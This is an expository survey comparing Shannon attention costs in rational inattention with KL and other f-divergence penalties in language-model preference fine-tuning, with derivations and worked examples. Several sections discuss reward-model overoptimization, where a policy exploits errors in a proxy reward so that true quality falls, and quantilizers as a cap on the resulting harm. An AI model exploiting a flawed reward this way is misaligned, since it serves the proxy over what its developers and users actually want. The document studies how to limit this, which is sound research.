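# Alternatives to Shannon information costs and KL penalties in rational inattention and language-model fine-tuning

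## Two fields that penalize departure from a default

Rational inattention is an economic theory about people who cannot absorb all the information available to them and so choose what to learn before they act. Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which developers push a model towards the responses that people prefer. Both lead to the mathematical problem of maximizing an expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from some default behaviour. In both fields, the standard penalty comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, and researchers have proposed replacements. The replacements matter because two penalties applied to identical payoffs can lead to quite different choices.

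### Paying for attention

The economist Christopher Sims wanted to explain why people react slowly and erratically to news they could easily look up. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that a person's actions can depend on what she observes only through a communication channel that, like a modem, has finite capacity. A follow-up, *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006), describes the price of information as the shadow price of that capacity, meaning the utility that a little more capacity would bring. Much of the later literature replaces the hard limit with a constant cost per unit of information.

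The unit comes from entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. A belief that gives probability $p_k$ to state $k$ has entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which equals $\log M$ for $M$ equally likely states. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal lowers entropy. If a person thinks two states are equally likely, her belief has entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and learning the state for certain costs $0.69\lambda$ at a price of $\lambda$ per unit. A signal that is right nine times in ten leaves an entropy of 0.33 and costs $0.37\lambda$, so going from 90% to 100% accuracy accounts for almost half the cost of certainty.

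One justification for this cost is based on a model in which a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions and incurs a cost for each one. Mutual information is then proportional to the expected number of questions. Sims himself thought the measure a poor fit for some kinds of learning. A clinical trial and a look outside to check for rain can each settle a fifty-fifty question and so yield one bit, but nobody would expect them to cost the same.

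What does a person do when she faces this cost? Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out the answer for a choice among $N$ actions with unknown payoffs $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The agent starts with a prior belief about the payoffs, picks a signal of any form she likes, updates her belief and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Paying to tell apart two signals that lead to the same action would be a waste, so an optimal plan needs only one signal per action. The signals then drop out of the problem. What remains is to choose $P_i(v)$, the probability of taking action $i$ when the payoffs are $v$, at a cost of $\lambda$ times the mutual information between action and payoffs. The optimal probabilities are

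$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}},$$

where $P_i^0$ is the average frequency of action $i$ over all the payoffs that the agent thinks possible. Without the weights $P_i^0$ this would be the logit rule, the most common model of discrete choice in applied economics, and it does reduce to that rule when the prior gives the agent no way to tell the actions apart. Otherwise the weights tilt her towards actions that looked good before she learned anything.

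The agent also chooses the weights $P_j^0$, to maximize the expected value of $\lambda \log \sum_j P_j^0 e^{v_j/\lambda}$. In a simplified version of Matějka and McKay's commuting example, a traveller can take a train worth 0.6 for certain, or a bus worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal odds. Her price of information is $\lambda = 0.5$. She takes the bus 31% of the time on average, about 50% of the time when it is fast and 12% when it is slow. If the train is worth 0.75 instead, the weight on the bus falls to zero, as it does for any train value above about 0.72. She then stops gathering information and always takes the train, even though the bus would be the better choice half the time. In their survey *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) report that rationally inattentive agents most often consider only a few of the available actions, even when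 those actions form a continuum.

### Fine-tuning against a learned reward

For each prompt $x$, a language model gives a probability to every possible response $y$. Reinforcement learning calls such a rule a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference fine-tuning starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. Developers sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which of the two is better. To turn these comparisons into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which

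$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

A response that scores two points higher than the alternative is chosen about 88% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Developers then look for the scoring function, usually a neural network, that makes the recorded choices most probable. The result, $\hat r$, is the proxy reward, a learned stand-in for what people want.

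The next step is to find a policy that scores well on $\hat r$ without moving too far from the reference. The standard objective, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set it out, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

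Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and $\beta$ is the penalty strength.

This problem has an exact solution. Let $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each prompt. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward, which actual training only approximates.

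### The same exponential

| | Rational inattention | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | $P_i(v) \propto P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}$ | $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ |
| Default | average frequency of each action, which the agent chooses | reference policy, which the developer fixes in advance |
| Price of departure | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ |
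| Payoff | true payoff, which the agent pays to learn about | proxy reward, which may be wrong |

In both rules, an extra $0.69\lambda$ (or $0.69\beta$) of payoff doubles an option's odds against every other option, whatever the odds were to begin with. The penalties are also related, because mutual information is an average KL divergence: the divergence of the agent's choice probabilities in each state from her average choice frequencies, averaged over states. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) notes that, among all distributions that do not vary with the state, her average frequencies make this average divergence smallest. The inattentive agent is therefore penalized for departing from a default, as the language model is, but she chooses the default herself.

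The agent's freedom to choose her default is why the bus's probability could fall to zero. A language model under a KL penalty has a fixed default, and the exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so every response the reference policy could produce stays possible. The inattentive agent's default also has to be the same in every state, because she sets it before she learns about the state, whereas a reference policy can differ from prompt to prompt.

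The last row of the table shows that the two fields use the penalty for different purposes. In economics, the cost of information is a hypothesis about people's limits, and an experiment can refute it. A language model has no comparable limit and could produce an unusual response as easily as a common one. Developers add the penalty because they do not trust the proxy reward for responses far from the data used to build it, and they can choose another penalty if it gives better protection.

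### Other ways to measure departure

The KL divergence is one of a large family of penalties called f-divergences, which depend on the density ratio of a response, $t = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A ratio of 4 means that training has made the response four times as likely. An f-divergence is the average of $f(t)$ over the reference policy, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$, so the penalty is zero when the two policies agree. Convexity keeps it from going negative. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t) = \tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues propose as a replacement.

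Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training moves these to 0.6 and 0.4. The density ratios are 2/3 for A and 4 for B. The KL divergence is $0.9 \cdot \tfrac23 \log \tfrac23 + 0.1 \cdot 4 \log 4 \approx 0.31$, and the chi-squared divergence is $\tfrac12 (0.9 \cdot \tfrac19 + 0.1 \cdot 9) = 0.5$. These totals are hard to compare on their own because rescaling $\beta$ would rescale either of them.

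The derivative $f'$, known as the link function, is more informative. At an optimum where both responses have positive probability, the reward gap between them must equal $\beta$ times the difference between their values of $f'$. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one to the other would improve the objective. For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, so raising B from 10% to 40% takes a reward advantage of $\beta \log 6 \approx 1.8\beta$. For the chi-squared divergence, $f'(t) = t - 1$, and the same change takes about $3.3\beta$.

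The two penalties also differ in how they affect a policy's support, the set of responses with positive probability. Suppose B's reward advantage grows to $10\beta$. Under the KL penalty, A keeps a probability of about 0.0004, and no finite advantage would bring it to zero. Under the chi-squared penalty, A's probability reaches zero when the advantage reaches $10\beta$, leaving only B in the support.

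### When the reward is wrong

All of this matters more because the proxy reward is only roughly accurate, and mostly for responses like those that people compared. As training raises the proxy reward, the policy can drift towards responses whose scores are too high. Overoptimization is a fall in true quality while the proxy reward is still rising.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell. The gain in gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one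 with the highest proxy score, and $d(a - b \log d)$ under reinforcement learning. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back to zero at $d = a/b$. They fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

Two of Gao and colleagues' findings bear on the choice of penalty. They calculated that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. The gold score fell, so the errors must have been of some other kind. They also found that adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warned that this last result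 could be sensitive to their training settings.

The reinforcement-learning curve also appears in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve to the rate at which GPT-4, as judge, prefers a model's answers, and the curve's error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

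How far a policy can safely depart from its default depends on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within a KL budget of $K$ can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of $K$ and $\log M$, and raising the KL budget much beyond $\log M$ only increases exposure to the proxy's errors. They tested how the gain depends on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained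 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, although for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ did almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool rather than training policies.

Huang and colleagues go further, arguing that the KL divergence is too weak a guard where preference data are thin, and that part of the damage is avoidable with the data already in hand. For example, under a KL penalty, a response that the reference policy would produce once in a million tries becomes as likely as all other responses combined if its reward exceeds theirs by about $14\beta$. That response may be a brilliant answer that the reference model almost never finds, or one whose proxy reward is far too high.

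How much more reward should a response need as it gets rarer? Which ordinary responses should keep a positive probability once a few others score far above them? If the proxy reward is wrong, how far can true quality fall below that of the reference policy?

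## How each divergence shapes the optimal policy

For any f-divergence, the derivative $f'$ determines both how much extra reward a rare response needs and whether a low-scoring response gets zero probability. One prompt is enough for the argument, so $r(y)$ denotes the proxy reward of response $y$, and $t(y)$ denotes its density ratio.

### The condition for an optimum

The policy has to maximize

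$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

Suppose we raise the probability of response $y$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Expected reward rises by $\varepsilon\, r(y)$. The penalty rises by $\varepsilon \beta f'(t(y))$, because the $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in front of $f$ cancels the one in the denominator of $t(y)$. The net gain per unit of probability is therefore $r(y) - \beta f'(t(y))$.

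As in the earlier two-response case, no transfer of probability can help at an optimum, so the net gain must have the same value, $\lambda$, for every response with positive probability. A response with zero probability may fall short of $\lambda$, since it has nothing left to give up. Solving for the density ratio gives

$$t(y) = \begin{cases} (f')^{-1}\!\left(\dfrac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right) & \text{if } \dfrac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta} > f'(0), \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

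The remaining unknown, $\lambda$, is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one or, equivalently, makes the ratios average to one under the reference policy. When $f$ is strictly convex, raising $\lambda$ lowers every positive ratio, so only one value satisfies this condition.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives this condition with Lagrange multipliers. It also gives a shortcut that applies $(f')^{-1}$ to $r/\beta$ and then divides by a normalizing constant. The shortcut works for the KL divergence because subtracting $\lambda$ inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. For other divergences it gives the wrong policy, because $\lambda$ has to stay inside $(f')^{-1}$.

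Adding a constant to every reward raises $\lambda$ by the same constant and doesn't change the policy, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. The policy therefore doesn't depend on the additive constant that Bradley-Terry comparisons leave undetermined. We can combine the two cases of the formula using the convex conjugate, $f^*(s) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\,(st - f(t))$, whose derivative gives the optimal ratio, $t = (f^*)'((r-\lambda)/\beta)$. Bloedel and colleagues state their optimality condition for attention costs in this conjugate form.

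### The ratio for each divergence

Putting particular functions into the condition gives the following rules. The value of $\lambda$ differs from row to row.

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $f'(t)$ | Optimal density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t \log t$ | $\log t + 1$ | $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ | $t - 1$ | $\max\{0,\; 1 + (r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ |
| Mixed chi-squared | $\tfrac12 (t-1)^2 + t\log t$ | $t + \log t$ | $W\!\left(e^{(r-\lambda)/\beta}\right)$ |
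| Forward KL | $-\log t$ | $-1/t$ | $\beta/(\lambda - r)$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $t\log t - (t+1)\log\frac{t+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2t}{1+t}$ | $1/\left(2e^{(\lambda - r)/\beta} - 1\right)$ |
| Power family | $\dfrac{t^{1-\alpha} - (1-\alpha)t - \alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $(1 - t^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | $\left(1 - \alpha (r-\lambda)/\beta\right)^{-1/\alpha}$ |

The chi-squared divergence adds the same amount to the ratio for each extra unit of reward, whereas KL multiplies the ratio by the same factor. As long as the chi-squared rule has not cut off any response, $\lambda$ is the average reward under the reference policy, $\bar r$, and $t = 1 + (r - \bar r)/\beta$. A response whose reward is $5\beta$ above average becomes six times as likely as under the reference policy. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues omit the factor of ½ from the chi-squared divergence, so their penalty strength $\beta$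 corresponds to $2\beta$ here.

The solution for the mixed penalty can't be written in elementary functions because it involves the Lambert function $W$, the inverse of $x \mapsto x e^x$. Let $z = (r-\lambda)/\beta$. Huang and colleagues show in their Proposition 4.1 that the ratio lies between $z/2$ and $z$ when $z \ge 1$, and between $e^{z-e}$ and $e^z$ when $z \le 1$. So the rule is close to linear for responses that training favours and close to exponential for those it suppresses.

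Under the forward KL divergence, the ratio is $\beta$ divided by the distance between the reward and $\lambda$, which has to exceed the highest reward of any response the reference policy can produce. The ratio climbs steeply as a reward approaches $\lambda$. This rule also turns up in planning. Monte-Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use, simulates many lines of play and divides its simulations among the available moves. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) argues that the shares approximate the forward-KL optimum, with the program's learned move probabilities as the reference policy. (It calls the divergence "reversed" KL, a reminder to check the formula before trusting the name.)

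Rearranging the forward-KL rule gives $r + \beta/t = \lambda$, so every response has the same total of reward plus a bonus that grows as the policy favours the response less. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets this total as an upper confidence bound, the optimistic score that tree search uses to pick its next move. In that setting, $\beta$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the estimated values of the moves gradually outweigh the learned probabilities.

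The Cressie-Read power family includes several of these rules as special cases. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the chi-squared divergence, letting $\alpha$ approach 0 gives the KL divergence, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the forward KL divergence. When $\alpha$ is negative and the bracket in the table's last entry falls below zero, the ratio is zero. The ratio grows like a power of the reward for negative $\alpha$, grows exponentially at $\alpha = 0$, and approaches infinity at a finite reward for positive $\alpha$.

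### How much reward a rare response needs

Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the rarer one has reference probability $p$. For the rarer response to reach a probability of one half, its ratio of policy to reference probability must rise to $1/(2p)$, and the other response's ratio must fall to $1/(2(1-p))$. The reward advantage it needs is again $\beta$ times the difference in $f'$ between the two ratios.

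| Reference probability | Chi-squared | KL | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $4.4\beta$ | $2.2\beta$ | $1.6\beta$ | $0.8\beta$ |
| 1 in 100 | $49\beta$ | $4.6\beta$ | $2.0\beta$ | $1.1\beta$ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $500{,}000\beta$ | $13.8\beta$ | $2.0\beta$ | $1.1\beta$ |

The reward advantage that a response needs to reach half of the probability grows in proportion to $1/p$ under the chi-squared penalty and with the logarithm of $1/p$ under the KL penalty. The mixed penalty requires the sum of these two amounts. Under the forward KL penalty, the required advantage never exceeds $2\beta$, so beyond a certain point a response's rarity hardly matters. An error of a few $\beta$ in the proxy reward of a one-in-a-million response could raise that response's probability to one half under the forward KL penalty, but would make no visible difference under the chi-squared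 penalty.

The same contrast holds with any number of responses. Let the rewards span a range of at most $R$. Proposition 4.2 of Huang and colleagues gives, up to constant factors,

$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\lesssim\; t_{\text{mixed}} \;\lesssim\; 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}, \qquad\qquad e^{-R/\beta} \;\lesssim\; t_{\text{KL}} \;\lesssim\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

The upper bound for the mixed penalty has a short proof. The ratios $t$ average to one, so some response has $t \le 1$ and therefore $t + \log t \le 1$. For any other response, $t + \log t$ is larger by at most $R/\beta$, so it is at most $1 + R/\beta$. If that response has $t \ge 1$, then $\log t$ isn't negative, so $t$ is also at most $1 + R/\beta$. The same bound holds for the pure chi-squared penalty, because its link function is $t$ minus a constant.

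At $R = 10\beta$, the ceiling is 11 under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 under KL. A KL-regularized policy approaches its ceiling when the best response is very rare and nearly all other responses score near the bottom of the range, which is exactly when one would want to check the best response's score.

The ceiling also affects how many draws it takes to sample from the optimal policy without training. Rejection sampling, a standard method, draws a response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability $t/M$, where $M$ is at least the largest ratio. It takes about $M$ draws on average to accept one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this method for the chi-squared optimum, where the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to $R/\beta$, whereas for the KL optimum it can grow exponentially in $R/\beta$.

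The forward KL divergence has nearly the opposite pair of bounds. If $\lambda$ equaled the highest reward plus $\beta$, no ratio could exceed one, so the true $\lambda$ is no larger. Every ratio is therefore at least $\beta/(\beta + R)$. At $R = 10\beta$, an ordinary response keeps at least an eleventh of its reference probability, whereas under KL it may keep as little as $e^{-10}$, or one part in 22,000. But a rare response's ratio is limited only by the requirement that probabilities cannot exceed one.

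### Losing options and gaining new ones

The limit of $f'(t)$ as $t$ falls to zero, written $f'(0)$, determines whether the optimal policy can drop a response that the reference policy supports. It measures how much the penalty falls, per unit of probability, when a response with zero probability is given a little. If $f'(0) = -\infty$, this reduction outweighs any finite reward gap, so every response in the reference policy's support keeps some probability. If $f'(0)$ is finite, a response with a low enough reward gets zero probability.

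The limit of $f'(t)$ as $t$ grows, written $f'(\infty)$, determines the cost of responses that the reference policy never produces. A response with probability $m$ under the new policy and $p$ under the reference policy adds $p\,f(m/p)$ to the divergence, and this term tends to $m f'(\infty)$ as $p$ shrinks to zero. If $f'(\infty)$ is infinite, any positive $m$ has infinite cost in this limit, so the optimal policy never produces the response. If $f'(\infty)$ is finite, the optimal policy can produce the response when its reward is large enough.

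| Divergence | $f'(0)$ | $f'(\infty)$ | Keeps every reference option? | Keeps out options the reference lacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ | yes | yes |
| Mixed chi-squared | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ | yes | yes |
| Chi-squared | $-1$ | $\infty$ | no | yes |
| Forward KL | $-\infty$ | $0$ | yes | no |
| Jensen-Shannon | $-\infty$ | $\log 2$ | yes | no |
| Total variation | $-\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | no | no |

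Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write the condition on $f'(0)$ as the requirement that zero lie outside the domain of $f'$. Both papers focus on divergences that satisfy it, because for those the reward is $\beta f'(t)$ plus a constant. This formula doesn't hold for a dropped response. Once the response's ratio reaches zero, lowering its reward further doesn't change the policy, so the reward can't be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues added the KL term to their chi-squared penalty to remove this obstacle, and a later section explains how this matters for training. They prove the same guarantee for any weight on the KL term greater than zero and at most one.

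Within the power family, only the KL divergence has both properties, because $f'(0)$ is finite for negative $\alpha$ and $f'(\infty)$ is finite for positive $\alpha$. A sum of two penalties has an infinite slope wherever either one does, so the mixed penalty also has both properties.

Total variation, with $f(t) = \tfrac12 |t-1|$, has a kink at $t = 1$ and needs separate treatment. Moving a unit of probability from a response at or below its reference probability to one at or above its own adds $\tfrac12\beta$ to the penalty for each response, or $\beta$ in total, however far the policy has already moved. So any response that scores more than $\beta$ below the best one loses all its probability to it, and the remaining responses keep their reference probabilities.

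A language model's output layer normally gives some probability to every possible next token, so hardly any response lies strictly outside the reference policy's support. But $f'(\infty)$ still matters for responses so rare that the reference policy would never produce them in practice. The optimal policy's probability of such responses shrinks in proportion to their reference probability under KL, but need not shrink at all under the forward KL divergence.

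### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a common response probability 0.90, an uncommon one 0.09 and a rare one 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The optimal policies below list probabilities in the same order.

| Penalty | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed chi-squared | (0.84, 0.13, 0.03) | (0.16, 0.59, 0.25) |
| Chi-squared | (0.79, 0.17, 0.04) | (0, 0.72, 0.28) |
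| KL | (0.67, 0.18, 0.15) | (almost 0, almost 0, almost 1) |
| Forward KL | (0.30, 0.04, 0.66) | (0.03, 0.004, 0.97) |
| Jensen-Shannon | (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) | (almost 0, almost 0, almost 1) |

The chi-squared entries are easy to check by hand. The average reward under the reference policy is $0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 3 = 0.12$. At $\beta = 1$ the ratios are therefore 0.88, 1.88 and 3.88, and multiplying by the reference probabilities gives the entry in the table. For KL, the weights are $0.90$, $0.09e \approx 0.245$ and $0.01e^3 \approx 0.201$, which sum to 1.346. For the forward KL divergence, $\lambda$ has to solve

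$$\frac{0.90}{\lambda} + \frac{0.09}{\lambda - 1} + \frac{0.01}{\lambda - 3} = 1,$$

and the solution is $\lambda \approx 3.015$, barely above the highest reward.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the same chi-squared calculation would give the common response a ratio of $1 - 0.12/0.1 = -0.2$, but a ratio can't be negative. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives an algorithm that removes responses, starting with the lowest reward, until the remaining ones have valid ratios. Here it removes only the common response. Solving again for the other two gives $\lambda = 0.3$ and ratios of 8 and 28. At any $\beta$ below 0.12, the optimal policy never gives the common response, even though the reference policy gives it nine times in ten.

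At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under KL puts almost all its probability on the rare response. The common response keeps a positive probability, but it is below one in a hundred billion, compared with 3% under the forward KL divergence. A guarantee of positive probability is therefore weak unless we also know how small that probability can get.

Suppose the rare response's reference probability drops to one in a billion, and the common response gains the difference. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the rare response a probability of about two in a hundred million. Under the forward KL penalty, the rare response still gets 65%.

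The same $\beta$ can allow very different amounts of movement under the three basic penalties, so the table's results at $\beta = 1$ don't establish that chi-squared is the most cautious and forward KL the least. All three have equal curvature at the reference policy, since $f''(1) = 1$ for each, and when $\beta$ is large they all reduce to $t \approx 1 + (r - \bar r)/\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, for instance, the rare response gets 1.29% under chi-squared, 1.33% under KL and 1.40% under forward KL. The differences are larger further from the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the reference is 0.06 under the chi-squared penalty, 0.33 under KL and 2.4 under forward KL.

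The remaining rows have different curvatures, 2 for the mixed penalty and ½ for Jensen-Shannon, so at a given $\beta$ the mixed penalty is stricter and Jensen-Shannon is looser. Halving $\beta$ offsets the mixed penalty's higher curvature. At $\beta = 0.5$, the mixed penalty gives (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), close to the chi-squared policy at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, which corresponds to chi-squared at 0.1, it gives the common response a probability of about six in a million, so most of the 16% in the table comes from the stricter setting.

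A fairer test adjusts $\beta$ so that each policy has the same KL divergence from the reference, here 0.33. The probabilities below are rounded.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.363 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| KL | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Forward KL | 2.545 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The KL penalty necessarily has the highest expected reward here, because it finds the best policy for a given KL divergence. The chi-squared penalty puts the least probability on the rare response, but it also lowers the probability of the common response the most, and the difference goes to the uncommon one. The forward KL penalty keeps the most probability on the common response and also puts the most on the rare one. Limiting rare options and preserving common ones are different properties, and in this example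 a penalty that does better on one does worse on the other.

A ceiling on the ratio protects against a proxy reward that wildly overrates a few responses the reference policy almost never gives, while a floor is more useful if the model may stop giving ordinary answers that many people want. The mixed penalty's ceiling grows only linearly with $R/\beta$, and its floor guarantees no more than KL's does.

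### A hard cap on the density ratio

One can also impose the ceiling directly by setting $f$ to zero for ratios $t$ up to some cap $M$ and to infinity above it. Smoother penalties proportional to $(t/M)^k$ approach this one as $k$ grows, because they shrink to zero for ratios below $M$ and grow without bound for ratios above it.

When each response's probability is capped at $M$ times its reference probability, $\beta$ no longer matters. The optimal policy raises the highest-reward response to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. The last response to receive any probability may get less than its cap, and all lower-ranked responses get zero. Apart from that last response, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the top $1/M$ of its responses, ranked by reward.

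Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that chooses in this way a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. She was concerned about agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. The announcement gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

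The cap limits such damage even if nobody can say in advance what the damage would be. Let $C(y) \ge 0$ be any hidden cost of choosing $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,t\,C\,] \le M\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[C].$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has $M = 10$, so its expected cost is at most ten times that of the reference policy. If the reference policy would cause a crash once in a million tries, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. Conversely, any policy that meets this bound for every possible cost must keep each response's ratio at or below $M$, because the cost could be 1 on that response and 0 on all others. So no such policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than the quantilizer.

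In the three-response example, a cap of 10 gives the policy (0, 0.90, 0.10) and a cap of 2 gives (0.80, 0.18, 0.02). These policies depend only on the order of the rewards. Raising the rare response's reward from 3 to 3,000 would change neither of them, whereas under the chi-squared penalty a large enough reward would move all of the probability to that response. Errors in the proxy reward therefore affect a quantilizer only if they change the ranking, for example by putting a bad response at the top. The cap also applies to excellent responses, so at $M = 10$, one that the reference policy produces once in a million tries will appear at most once in 100,000, however high its reward.

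## Attention costs beyond Shannon entropy in economics

Mutual information is still the standard attention cost, largely because economists can solve models that use it. Once they know how often the agent takes each action on average, the exponential formula gives her choices in every state. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) asked which pattern of choices would show that a person faced this cost rather than a similar one.

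### Why only payoffs matter under Shannon's cost

Caplin and colleagues' answer is an axiom called Invariance under Compression. Under this axiom, if each action's payoff is the same in two states, a person chooses each action with the same probability in both, and merging the states doesn't change her behaviour. They compare the axiom to constant spending shares, the pattern that distinguishes the Cobb-Douglas utility function from all others.

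Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, gives an example in which the axiom looks too strong. A screen shows 100 balls, each red or blue. The number of red balls is 40, 49, 51 or 60, with equal odds. A person can accept a prize worth $y$ if most of the balls are blue and $-y$ if most are red, or reject it and get nothing. If $y = 2.1\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the price of information, the exponential formula predicts that she accepts 89% of the time whether 40 or 49 balls are red, although 49 is surely harder to judge because it is so close to a tie.

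The prediction follows because entropy is additive. Uncertainty about the four counts equals uncertainty about which colour has the majority plus the uncertainty about the count that would remain once she knew the colour. If she behaved differently at 40 and 49, her signal would have to carry information about the count beyond the majority colour. That extra information would raise her information cost without benefiting her.

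Mutual information cannot represent how similar two states are. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, trace this to the cost of a very small amount of information. Under Shannon's cost, the term for a pair of states $x$ and $x'$ depends only on the product of their probabilities, so when all states are equally likely, every pair is equally hard to tell apart. That is reasonable when states differ only in labels or bookkeeping, but much less so when someone has to tell them apart by looking at a screen.

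### Pricing each belief separately

Most of the alternatives keep one feature of Shannon's cost. A signal leaves a person with one of several possible beliefs, called posteriors, and their average has to equal her prior belief. Let $\mu$ be the prior and $Q(\gamma)$ the probability of ending up with posterior $\gamma$. A cost is posterior-separable if

$$K(\mu, Q) = \sum_\gamma Q(\gamma)\, T_\mu(\gamma) - T_\mu(\mu),$$

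where $T_\mu$ is a strictly convex function. Each posterior has its own price, and the total is the average price, measured from the price of learning nothing. Choosing $T_\mu$ to be $-\lambda$ times entropy gives Shannon's cost. Caplin and colleagues characterize the whole class mainly by an axiom called Separability, under which one can replace an action without disturbing the behaviour attached to the others.

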